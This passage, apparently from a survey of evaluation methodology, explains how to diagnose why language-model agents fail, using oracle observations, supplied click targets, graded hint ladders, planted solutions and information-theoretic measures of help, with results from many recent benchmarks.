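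Small differences take very large samples to confirm. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two older models that disagreed on 241 questions of a language benchmark and split them 121 to 120. By its formula, confirming a difference that small would take about 2.4 million questions. A null result from a small experiment therefore doesn't rule out a sizable effect. For example, the models solved two fewer of 45 runs when the maze rules were explained. If the runs are treated as independent, this result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 16.

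Fixes and breaks are also more informative than the gap when comparing models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, using a small sample of practice questions. They then tested GPT-5.4-mini with the harnesses on 3,900 questions about what people in short scenarios believe or want. On average, the eight strongest harnesses fixed 83% of the answers the model got wrong by itself and broke 7% of those it got right. The best one fixed 1,717 answers and broke 105, a net gain of 41 percentage points.

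At these rates, the gap depends on the model's unaided success rate. If an aid repairs a share F of wrong answers and breaks a share B of right ones, a model with unaided success rate p gains F(1 − p) − Bp. With F at 83% and B at 7%, a model that starts at 50% gains 38 points, one that starts at 92% gains almost nothing, and one that starts at 98% loses about 5. When Qian and colleagues gave harnesses to a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of harness-writer and benchmark. It dropped to 96% on average on the benchmark where it started at 98%, but it also dropped on one where it started at 82%, where the formula gives a gain of 9 points. The rates evidently differ between models and benchmarks, so an evaluator can't assume that rates measured on one apply to another.

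The large gain for GPT-5.4-mini also doesn't show which ability the model had lacked. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without the model's help. The harness had replaced most of the policy along with the information.

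## Supplying correct observations

A gain from an oracle observation can be credited to perception only if the description is accurate and does none of the reasoning for the model. Replacing the raw input with the description gives a cleaner test than supplying both, but it also removes whatever the description leaves out. If the shop agent gets a transcript of the dashboard that omits the clock, it can no longer tell how old the readings are. An agent that gets both keeps the clock, but it may still trust its own misreading of the picture. A program that copies the description from a simulator's own data makes no reading errors, but a second model writing the description may make as many as the model under test.

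### Describing each image in isolation

Wang and colleagues had models write the descriptions for three sets of visual puzzles. Mini-ARC is a reduced version of the ARC grid puzzles. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings and must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. The drawings in one group share a concept that those in the other lack. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects were present when a board lit up or stayed dark, and must predict what the board will do with a new set of objects.

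In the ordinary test, a vision-language model receives all the images of a puzzle at once and answers. In the two-stage pipeline, a model first describes each image separately, prompted to note features such as objects, colours and shapes. The solver then receives the images and the descriptions together. Because each description covers only one image, it can mention a green cross in the top left corner but not that the cross has moved since the previous image. That would reveal part of the rule, which the solver has to find for itself.

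With its own descriptions, GPT-4o improved from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, improved from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 solved the puzzles, the ACRE score rose to 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93% working alone, so its descriptions closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models.

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong.

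| Puzzles sampled | Descriptions | Failures | Perception | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC (50) | None | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC (50) | By the same model | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | None | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | By the same model | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (50) | None | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE (50) | By the same model | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE (50) | By GPT-4o | 9 | 0 | 9 |

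By these labels, perception caused 103 of the 120 unaided failures. The models' own descriptions reduced that number to 62, while reasoning failures doubled from 17 to 34. Some of the extra reasoning failures came from puzzles that the earliest-error rule had counted as perception failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that operate software.

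When the model describes the images itself, the descriptions remove 13% of its failures on Mini-ARC, 29% on Bongard-LOGO and 16% on ACRE. This fraction, the perceptual share, is much smaller than the labels suggest. One reason is that a model that misreads an image will often describe it wrongly too, so these descriptions were not really oracle observations. When GPT-4o describes the images instead, the perceptual share on ACRE rises to 78% for the same solver and puzzles.

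### Does perception explain the whole gain?

Wang and colleagues argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions comes "solely" from easing the perception bottleneck. They reason that the pipeline makes the rule no easier to find, and possibly slightly harder, because the solver has more to read. But describing images in isolation only prevents clues from passing between them, so the descriptions could still help in other ways.

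Extra computation could also explain an improvement. A puzzle with ten example pairs can require about twenty separate descriptions, so the model generates far more text before it answers. This might help a model that read every image correctly but needed more computation to solve the puzzle. The change of format could help too, because GPT-4o may find patterns more easily in words than in pictures, even when it has identified everything in the pictures.

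A description of a single image can also contain an inference, as when it calls five cells a cross. In a Bongard-LOGO puzzle, if the description of every drawing in one group mentions symmetry, the solver only has to spot the repeated word. The prompt also directs the model to the kinds of features the rules depend on, which helps it notice those features as well as read them.

The ACRE comparison is better evidence. LLaVA-1.5 received a separate description of each image in both versions of the pipeline, and replacing its own descriptions with GPT-4o's raised its score by 48 points. Extra computation at the solving stage can't easily account for that gain, so the content of the descriptions evidently mattered a great deal. However, GPT-4o may have supplied better inferences as well as better readings of the images. "Mostly perception" is therefore a reasonable conclusion for this pair of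 models on ACRE, but "solely" is too strong. Both models have long been superseded, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Reading the state from the game's own data

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games. For Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, its perception module avoids faulty descriptions by copying the board from the game's own data. The model gets a table of coordinates, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)", in place of the screenshot. For Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 describes the screen instead. The module made less difference in those two games, but that may be because o3's descriptions were poor rather than because the models read the screens well.

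Without the harness, 60% of the runs by models that accept images beat random play. With the full harness, 86.7% did. But the full harness also includes a memory module, which stores recent moves and adds written reflections on them, so the improvement can't be attributed to perception alone.

To separate the two, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran six models with neither module, each module alone, and both (*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, 2025). They averaged three runs per condition. The table gives some of the scores, which are comparable only within a game.

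| Game and model | Neither | Perception only | Memory only | Both | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tetris, o4-mini | 15.0 | 38.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 | 10.2 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 73.3 | 107.0 | 106.7 | 100.4 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 73.7 | 98.1 | 106.0 | 100.4 |
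| Candy Crush, o4-mini | 110.7 | 32.0 | 202.3 | 487.3 | 116.5 |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The perception module accounts for all of o4-mini's improvement in this game, and memory adds nothing. GPT-4o and two other models scored zero in every condition. Correct observations were not enough to raise their scores, but these models may have misread the screenshots as well as planned badly, like the shop agent with two faults.

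The 2048 results mostly reflect the effect of the memory module. Without help, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did worse than random play, and memory brought them roughly level with it. Zhang and colleagues note that models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat moves the game has already rejected. A random player soon tries a different move. The memory module may therefore have just stopped the models from repeating rejected moves, and a score near random doesn't show that they had begun to plan.

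On Candy Crush, the effect of each module depended on whether the other was present. The perception module, which supplies the correct board, lowered o4-mini's score by 79 points on its own. The memory module alone raised it by 92, and the two together raised it by 377. An evaluator who tested only the perception module would have concluded that it harmed the model, while one who removed it from the full harness would have estimated that it added 285 points. These effect sizes are rough, because scores with both modules had a standard deviation of 198.

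An accurate table of coordinates corrects the model's misreadings, but it also makes spatial relations easier to work out. The model can use subtraction to check whether a box is next to a wall, instead of having to judge this from a picture. Some of the gain attributed to perception may therefore come from the easier format.

### When true observations don't help

In Zenkri and Brock's experiment, o1 did no better at solving a mechanical lock when given a correct list of its parts' positions than when given camera images. The lock, called the Lockbox, is a wooden panel with two sliding parts and two rotating parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The solver has to work out these dependencies by trial and error and then move one particular part within 20 steps. At each step, o1 chose a part, a robot arm tried to move it, and o1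 received a new observation. The researchers ran ten trials with colour photographs, ten with photographs and depth data, and ten with a list of the true positions.

o1 succeeded in eight of the ten trials with each kind of input. On average, it misjudged the result of its last move in 21.7% of steps with photographs, 26.8% with added depth data and 4.9% with the true list. Yet it reached its eighth success by step 11 with photographs and only by step 15 with the list. The list did contain enough information to solve the puzzle quickly. A strategy modelled on how people solve such boxes, using the same list, reached 80% by step 9 and eventually succeeded every time.

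With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The step counts of 11 and 15 each depend on a single trial, the slowest success in its condition, although the photographs were also ahead at most of the earlier points.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings themselves were helping. To test this, they built a simulated Lockbox without images and sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its last action had done, while the box itself behaved normally. They ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities of a false report, from 0% to 60%. The agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were true and in roughly 66%, about 2.85 times as many, when 40% were false. Success declined again with more noise. The rise from 23.3% to 66% is unlikely to be chance, even with 30 trials per condition.

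The apparent explanation is that false reports break repetitive loops. When a part doesn't move, the next true observation is identical to the last one, and the agent may repeat the same sequence of attempts. A false report gives it something new to respond to. The researchers counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops were most common with true reports and about 26% less common when 40% of outcomes were flipped. Across the simulation, looping was negatively correlated with success (−0.69).

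That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failed trial runs for all 20 steps and has more chances for repetition than a quick success. A more direct test would keep the reports true and have the harness block repeated sequences. The simulation also used GPT-4o instead of o1, partly to save money. Zenkri and Brock present its results as a plausible mechanism, not a direct explanation of the robot trials.

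Even so, the simulation shows that the change in score from an oracle observation does not necessarily measure how much misperception had lowered the score. It does so only if correcting an error never makes things worse. If the agent has a second fault, such as a tendency to loop, its misreadings may partly compensate for it. The change in score is then the benefit of accurate information minus the accidental help that is lost. A change of zero could mean that the model reads its input well, or that two sizeable effects cancel out.

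If the runs with 40% false reports count as the unaided condition and those with true reports as the aided one, the formula gives a perceptual share of about −130%, even though the unaided agent received wrong information in 40% of its steps. An evaluator can guard against this error by scoring perception separately. Zenkri and Brock did so by checking o1's account of each move, and they found frequent misreadings that the success rates had not shown.

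### Current models working from images alone

Newer models have replaced all those in these experiments, but frontier models still had serious trouble with some images in 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual questions at their highest effort settings. GPT-5.5 did best, with 9 correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 3. Three people averaged 96.1%. Difficult reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain the failures, though a question that is easy for people may still require reasoning that is hard for a model.

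In a control run with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 answered 2 of the 85 questions correctly without the image and did no better with it. The image improved its score only when the model could also reason at length. Getting information from an image may therefore take reasoning, which weakens the claim that descriptions give a model more room to work without affecting its reasoning.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks visual ability into narrower skills. Given three attempts at each item, models solved an average of 16.0% of the counting items and 31.6% of those that required recognising text. Before the benchmark added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of its 2,876 items in all three runs. Models with higher overall scores weren't better at every skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. With so many failures, correct observations could help on many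 items, but only a rerun that supplies them would show whether they do.

### Correct click targets

An agent that operates a program through screenshots has to decide what to press, which is planning, and then output its coordinates, which researchers call grounding. Supplying the correct coordinates should remove grounding errors and leave the planning errors. But giving an agent the coordinates of the right button also tells it which button to press. A list of every button with its coordinates would help with grounding while leaving the choice to the agent.

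*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came close to supplying correct targets. The benchmark has 2,257 screenshots, each with an instruction such as setting a slider to a particular value. The agent passes if its first action hits the right spot and produces the requested state. In the aided condition, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash described the target, predicted a box around it, and passed the coordinates to the model under test.

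With GPT-4o's boxes, the average success of Gemini 2.5 Flash across phone, web and desktop screens rose from 10.0% to 25.8%. ShowUI-2B, a small specialised model, rose only from 4.6% to 8.0%. Ji and colleagues conclude that locating, not high-level planning, is the main obstacle for current agents. Their experiment can't establish this, because its tasks each require a single action and so involve almost no planning. Gemini also failed about three quarters of the tasks even with the boxes. Some of those failures may have come from wrong boxes, since the researchers supplied predicted boxes rather than the true ones, which they had marked by hand for scoring.

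Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved to 24.1% when it predicted the boxes itself. It could evidently locate many targets that it missed when it had to find the target and act in a single step. Giving it only the description of the target left its scores almost unchanged, so extra text alone was not enough.

Another approach is to change one part of the agent at a time. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) kept the planning model fixed and swapped the model that locates targets, then did the reverse. Better locating raised success more than better planning did, and the paper concluded that locating was the main bottleneck.

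Supplying the plan instead of the target reverses the click-target experiment. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave three small models human-checked plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Turning each step into clicks and typing remained the main obstacle. Aghzal and colleagues call for better "perceptual grounding", but their agents read a text version of each page, so misread screenshots cannot explain the failures.

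*BEAP-Agent* (2026) holds the opposite view, that weak planning has replaced poor locating as the main cause of failure. This is plausible for simple clicks, because locating has improved. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives an accuracy of 97.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, a standard test of locating, and 76.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software with tiny targets. Only months earlier, the general-purpose models o3 and GPT-5 located just 20% to 30% of targets on a different test, in *GUI-360°* (2025). *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) points out that most tests of locating ask only for single clicks, and finds that coordinate errors are much more frequent on more complex operations, even for GPT-5.4.

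The main obstacle also depends on the software. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, allowing several labels per run. They counted a missed click only when the agent's stated reasoning named the right target. The missed-click rate was 27.5% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 70.0% on WebForge, whose web pages are crowded with small things to click. Misread screens were more common on OSWorld, at 73.1%.

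Choi and colleagues then gave the agent full screenshots from relevant earlier runs. Misread screens fell slightly, to 69.6%, but missed clicks rose to 36.1%. The researchers suggest that the extra images crowded the input with irrelevant detail. As in the Lockbox, accurate information had a drawback, and a success rate alone would have combined the benefit and the harm into one number.

*StateAct* (2026) describes a harness that comes closer to an oracle observation for current agents, because it gives them the program's internal state before any screenshot. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks, it raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 8.3% to 11.1%. On a benchmark of shorter tasks, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well with the harness as with a reference system. The harness also checks whether the agent has really finished, so program state may not explain all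 of the improvement on the long tasks.

With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 29 of the 108 long tasks. An audit attributed 38 of the other 79 to the agent's reasoning, the largest class of failure. But that class includes misread instructions, which an evaluator could instead count as perception failures.

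## Graded hints

A hint can add to a correct observation by supplying what matters in it, which rule applies, or what to do next. A hint ladder is a series of conditions, called rungs, each of which gives more of this information than the last. The evaluator runs the same task at every rung and looks for the one at which the model starts to succeed.

### Building a ladder

Suppose the shop agent frees the disk space but keeps restarting the three parts in the wrong order. The evaluator writes five hints to find out where the agent's inference from the old logs fails. With each hint, the agent also gets the ones above it in the table.

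| Rung | Hint for the shop agent | What the agent must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point to the evidence | The logs of past outages bear on this repair. | Notice what matters in them, infer the rule, apply it, act |
| Name the relevant feature | Compare the order in which the parts restarted. | Infer the rule, apply it, act |
| State the rule | A part runs only if the part it depends on is already running. | Work out the order, act |
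| Give a step | Restart the database first. | Work out the rest, act |
| Give the answer | The exact commands, in order. | Act |

An agent that first succeeds at the second rung had probably not noticed the right feature, since it could infer the rule once it looked there. An agent that needs the third rung probably had trouble finding the rule, and one that needs the fourth had trouble applying it. The top rung is worth running even though it leaves nothing to work out, because if the agent fails with the exact commands, the cause lies in its execution, the harness or the task itself.

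This ladder covers only one obstacle. If the agent had also misread the disk warning, the evaluator would need to correct the agent's observations first or build a second ladder for the dashboard.

Hints that point to something without giving it away are hard to write. In *Grading the Unspoken*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to reconcile two common, seemingly contradictory statements about "anomalies" in quantum physics. They then added a hint, asking whether the word has the same sense in both statements. Scores out of five rose for seven of the ten models and settings, stayed the same for two, and fell from 3 to 1 for GPT-4.1. Qwen3.5 rose from 0 to 4 with this hint, but only to 2 with a slightly different wording.

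Yu and colleagues think the hint adds no technical content, and conclude that the models already had the knowledge but did not find the right way to frame the problem. But answering the question depends on noticing the double meaning, so a hint that raises that possibility supplies much of the insight being tested. It therefore belongs higher on a ladder of hints than its wording suggests.

### Graduated prompting

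Psychologists gave children graded hints long before anyone gave them to language models. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help from someone more capable. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* traces dynamic testing largely to this idea. A dynamic test includes some teaching, often between two ordinary tests, because a child's unaided score does not always indicate their potential.

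Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed a structured version called graduated prompting. The tester has a fixed series of hints, from vague to specific, and gives the next one only when the child is still stuck. The child's score is the number of hints they need. Two children who both fail a problem unaided may get very different scores if one needs a single hint and the other needs to be shown the whole method. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) used this approach to score 66 pupils by the number and type of hints they needed.

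A child remembers the earlier hints and failed attempts, which suits a test of learning. When a language model gets the hints one after another in a single conversation, a model that succeeds on the third hint has also had two practice attempts and more text in which to reason. An evaluator can remove that advantage by starting a new run for each hint, since a model normally keeps nothing from one run to the next.

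### Stating the rule of a picture puzzle

The hint experiment by Hong and colleagues amounts to a short series of graded hints. Stating a puzzle's rule raised success from 12.2% to 51.1%. Their benchmark has ten puzzles of each of four kinds. Spatial puzzles require simulating operations such as folding and rotation, and logic puzzles require working through constraints on a grid or path. Rule-induction puzzles give examples of an invented rule or cipher, and knowledge puzzles depend on recognising an outside convention such as Morse code or wordplay.

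On the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 26.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 21.7%, and the other five models each scored below 1%. Most of the top three models' successes came from the spatial puzzles, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 80%. No model scored above 13.3% on any other kind of puzzle.

The control in the hint experiment, called the representation hint, described how to think of a puzzle's state, for example as a stack of opaque blades in an unknown order. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the weaker GPT-6 Luna attempted each of the ten puzzles three times under each of four conditions: with the representation hint, with the rule, with both, and with neither. Each condition therefore had 90 runs.

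| Puzzles | No hint | Representation | Rule | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial (2) | 38.9% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Logic (3) | 3.7% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Rule induction (3) | 0% | 3.7% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Knowledge (2) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| All ten | 12.2% | 16.7% | 51.1% | 57.8% |

Giving the models the rule added 35 successes, 23 of them on the three rule-induction puzzles. On the other seven puzzles, success rose from 17.5% to 36.5%, a large improvement, but most runs still failed. Across all ten puzzles, GPT-6 Astra rose from 23.3% to 70.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol from 13.3% to 66.7%. GPT-6 Luna rose only from zero to 16.7%, so finding the rule was evidently not its only obstacle.

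"Stating the rule" also left the agent with very different amounts of work in different puzzles. In one rule-induction puzzle, the hint gave the whole procedure: how a counter changes each round, which letters move, where the marker goes next and when to stop. An agent that could write code had little to do beyond reading the starting position and running the procedure. In two of the three logic puzzles, the rule referred to numbers that the drawings did not show, so the agent still had to deduce them. This probably explains part of the difference between 85.2% and 22.2%, so the difference should not be taken as a measure of how much better the models are at one kind of reasoning than another.

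The representation hints also help a little to show whether the models fail to discover rules because they misread the drawings or because they reason poorly. In one rule-induction puzzle, the hint was to read each dial as a grid of positions that are empty or hold a diamond or a ring. Such hints identify the objects in the drawings and how to group them, yet they raised rule induction only from 0 to 1 success in 27 runs. GPT-6 Astra also scored 80% on spatial puzzles, which use the same style of line drawing, suggesting that it can read such pictures fairly well. The evidence therefore favours a reasoning failure, at least for the two stronger models. A more direct test would add a rung that transcribes every example exactly but leaves out the rule. If the models still failed, misreading could not be the explanation.

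The models' success when given the rule shows that they can carry out the later steps, but not that they could never find the rule unaided. Of the 90 runs without a hint, 51 ran out of time, compared with 29 of those given the rule. Some of the 51 might have found the rule with another hour. Hong and colleagues think that most timeouts reflect poor search rather than too little time, which is plausible but would need testing with a longer limit. The few correct answers to rule-induction puzzles in the main evaluation do not show whether the models can find a rule unaided, since some agents had guessed a word that suited the puzzle's theme.

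### A solution the agent sees and ignores

A ladder works only if the model uses the hints it receives. But the agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often ignored the top rung, a complete solution planted in their environment. The researchers call this method solution injection and applied it to three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file in the working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through an extra command, described in the help text as returning the complete solution.

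The researchers counted a solution as seen if its name appeared in output the agent received, and as used if the agent then issued any command referring to it. The table gives the range across gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Command A. All three are well behind the best current models, so the rates may not hold for newer agents.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
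| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b did not open the solution file more often when its name was more explicit. It opened a file named "SOLUTION" in about 8.5% of runs. The rate was 7.0% when the name identified the file as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

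The researchers had GLM-4.7 judge what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each sighting. The judge found no case, on any benchmark, in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. Among the Terminal-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the file but did not use it, the model never mentioned the file in half, mentioned it without planning to look inside in 44.6%, and stated a preference for solving the task independently in 4.9%.

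This evidence depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them, and GLM-4.7 judged some of its own runs. However, the researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting quotations correct. Greater reasoning effort also raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. If the agent had been deliberately avoiding a trap, more thinking would be unlikely to make it open the file more often.

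The researchers then varied how the help reached gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. Without any solution, the model succeeded in 44.5% of runs.

| Condition | Planted file present? | File used | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted file only | Yes | 37.12% | 55.88% |
| Prompt to reflect when the file first appears | Yes | 53.33% | 60.00% |
| Solution written into the agent's first thought | No | – | 61.67% |
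| Solution written into the task prompt | No | – | 76.25% |
| Instruction to find the file and run it | Yes | 95.00% | 81.67% |

The baseline instructions already told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. When a basic prompt omitted this advice, the agent used the solution in only 23.12% of runs. The advice helped, but even with it, the agent ignored the file most of the time.

The prompt to reflect was only a generic question about whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant to the task. But it arrived just as the file appeared, which indicated that something in the latest output deserved attention. Use of the file rose by 16 points and success by only 4. Some of the agents that now opened the file might have succeeded anyway, and others may have opened it without following it.

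The third and fourth conditions supplied the same solution in different places. The success rate was almost 15 points higher when the solution was in the user's request than when it was in the agent's own first thought. So if an evaluator puts one hint in the system's instructions and a stronger one in the user's message, some of the difference in results may come from position. The middle two of the five conditions also had no planted file, so they differed from the others in more than how explicit the help was.

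Even with the explicit instruction, agents used the file in 95% of runs and succeeded in 81.67%, so in at least 13% of these runs an agent referred to a complete solution and still failed. In this set-up, 80% success on a lower rung would be close to the practical ceiling. The evaluator also needs to record whether a model used each hint, because an ignored hint gives the evaluator no evidence about whether the model could have completed the later steps.

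### The least help a question needs

Writing a separate ladder for every task takes a lot of work. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) automates this for multi-step questions. The paper calls its aids "scaffolds", but they are hints in the sense used here because each one states a fact. A "teacher" model splits a question into sub-tasks and solves them. It then writes one version of the question that reveals the first answer, another that reveals the first two, and so on until only the final step remains. The researchers keep a question only if the teacher can solve every version of it.

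In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The sub-tasks are to add up the eggs she uses (7), subtract them from 16 (9), and multiply by the price ($18). The score, k, is the smallest number of sub-task answers that must be revealed for the model to get the question right. A model that succeeds with no answers revealed has k = 0. One that fails with no answers revealed and with only the 7, but succeeds with both the 7 and the 9, has k = 2. If the model fails even when only the multiplication is left, the researchers set k to −1 and call the question intractable for that model.

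An and colleagues tested six small models, all several generations old, on date and time questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The method revealed differences that were not visible in the overall scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B got almost the same score on the time questions, 31.8% and 32.5%. Of 65 questions about finding meeting slots, 23% were intractable for Qwen and only 8% for Granite. But of 61 questions about converting and combining durations, Qwen solved 46% unaided and Granite only 21%. A developer would need to train the two models on different things to improve them.

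The revealed values themselves evidently caused most of the improvement. The researchers took time questions that three of the models had solved only with help and replaced the values with an empty placeholder. Success fell from 100%, which the choice of questions guaranteed, to between 7.6% and 14.4%.

However, k does not show that the model needed every answer it received. Once the model has the 9 in Janet's problem, it no longer needs the 7, so revealing only the 9 might have worked just as well. An and colleagues treat all the revealed steps together as the bottleneck and acknowledge that this makes it harder to attribute the failure to a single skill. To do that, an evaluator could also reveal each answer on its own.

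A first success may also be luck. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of four versions, regardless of what they reveal. It will solve at least one of them 59% of the time, and k will then make it look as if a particular hint made the difference. The researchers used a setting that makes a model give the same answer to the same text every time, but a small change in wording can still change the answer. In the placeholder test, rewriting the question without supplying any values fixed about one failure in eight, which gives an idea of the size of this effect.

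### Whether a right answer stays right

The score k also doesn't reflect what happens after the first success. If a model answers correctly with one hint and wrongly with two, the first answer may have been a lucky guess, or the second hint may have confused the model. *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Calais, Santos and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reversals in answers to 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam. In monotonic scaffolding, each stage adds correct information and removes none.

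The hints came from law professors' explanations, which a language model sorted into stages. The stages add, in order, the facts of the case, the legal issue, the name of the relevant law, its rule, how that rule applies to the case, and the conclusion. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the 17 models and settings. Jurema-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on Brazilian law.

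| Information supplied so far | GPT-5.2 (high) | Gemma 3 27B | Jurema-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 61% | 59% | 49% |
| Facts | 94% | 61% | 63% | 49% |
| Issue | 94% | 66% | 63% | 51% |
| Name of the law | 96% | 67% | 59% | 51% |
| Content of the rule | 99% | 88% | 70% | 66% |
| Application | 100% | 97% | 87% | 76% |
| Conclusion | 100% | 98% | 84% | 74% |

The facts made little difference, as expected, because they were already in the question. Calais and colleagues gave the name of the law in a separate stage to help distinguish memory from reasoning. For Gemma 3 27B, the name added one point and the content added 21. The model could apparently apply many rules that it did not know or could not recall from the name alone. If the hints had gone straight from the issue to the full rule, an evaluator could not have told whether identifying the law would have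 been enough.

The last row is a check on the test itself, because a model given the correct conclusion only has to match it to one of four options. Qwen2.5-7B still failed about a quarter of the questions, so some of its mistakes at lower stages may also have come from trouble matching answers or following the format rather than from weak legal reasoning.

Correct information sometimes made an answer worse. Jurema-7B's accuracy fell from 63% to 59% when it received the name of the law. Calais and colleagues examined questions that Jurema-7B got right without the name but wrong with it, and that two general-purpose Qwen models got right throughout. In most of these cases, Jurema-7B misstated what the law says. The name apparently prompted a false recollection, which the model then relied on.

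To penalise such reversals, the researchers propose "stable accuracy", which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly at every stage. This lowers the scores of mid-sized models by up to 30 percentage points, and they conclude that ordinary accuracy overestimates legal reasoning. But part of the drop comes from requiring seven correct answers in a row. Even if the hints never confused it, a model with an independent 95% chance of being correct at each stage would have a stable accuracy of only 70%.

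Some evidence suggests that the reversals are more than noise. When the researchers took the majority answer from three runs, with the options in a different order each time, the reversals became slightly less common but did not disappear. Their measure of fragility is harder to interpret. It counts the stages between a model's first success and its next failure, with zero for no later failure. The researchers treat lower scores as more stable, but a model that fails at the next stage scores 1, while one that fails three stages later scores 3. The share of questions with any reversal would be a clearer measure.

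### Measuring help in bits

Graded hints are in order, but how much more each one reveals than the last is unknown. A second hint may supply a trivial detail in one task and most of the solution in another. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit. A hint that identifies one of N equally likely possibilities supplies log₂ N bits, so it supplies one bit when there are two possibilities and three bits when there are eight.

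The shop's three parts can restart in six orders. If the agent considers all six equally likely, telling it the full order gives it log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Telling it only that the database comes first gives it log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Two orders then remain, so the agent still has one bit to find.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) used this idea in its tests of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, which have long been superseded. A human expert helped an agent by choosing among its proposed next steps. Choosing one of eight proposals counts as three bits of help, and the evaluator adds up the bits over the whole task. The total can distinguish two agents that both fail unaided. An agent that needs 3 bits can succeed with one such choice from the expert, while one that needs 30 depends on the expert throughout. This is useful when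 testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators want some warning before the success rate rises above zero.

Converting the total number of bits into a probability can make an agent look far less capable than it is, because several proposals at a step may be good enough. If an agent needs B bits, its chance of making all the same choices unaided would be 1 in 2 to the power B. For ten choices among eight proposals, B is 30 and the chance is about one in a billion. But if half of the proposals at each step were good enough, the agent would get through all ten steps by itself about once in a thousand attempts, because each choice needed only one bit and not the three that the calculation counts.

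Written hints are harder to measure in bits because no one can list all the rules that might have governed one of Hong and colleagues' picture puzzles, so there is no obvious N. An evaluator could instead estimate the probability p that the model would have produced the hint itself, and count −log₂ p bits. The same hint would then give fewer bits to a model that had nearly found the rule than to one that had made no progress, which fits the intuition that the first model needed less help. But p is difficult to estimate when the model almost never finds the rule, and the same rule can be worded in many ways.

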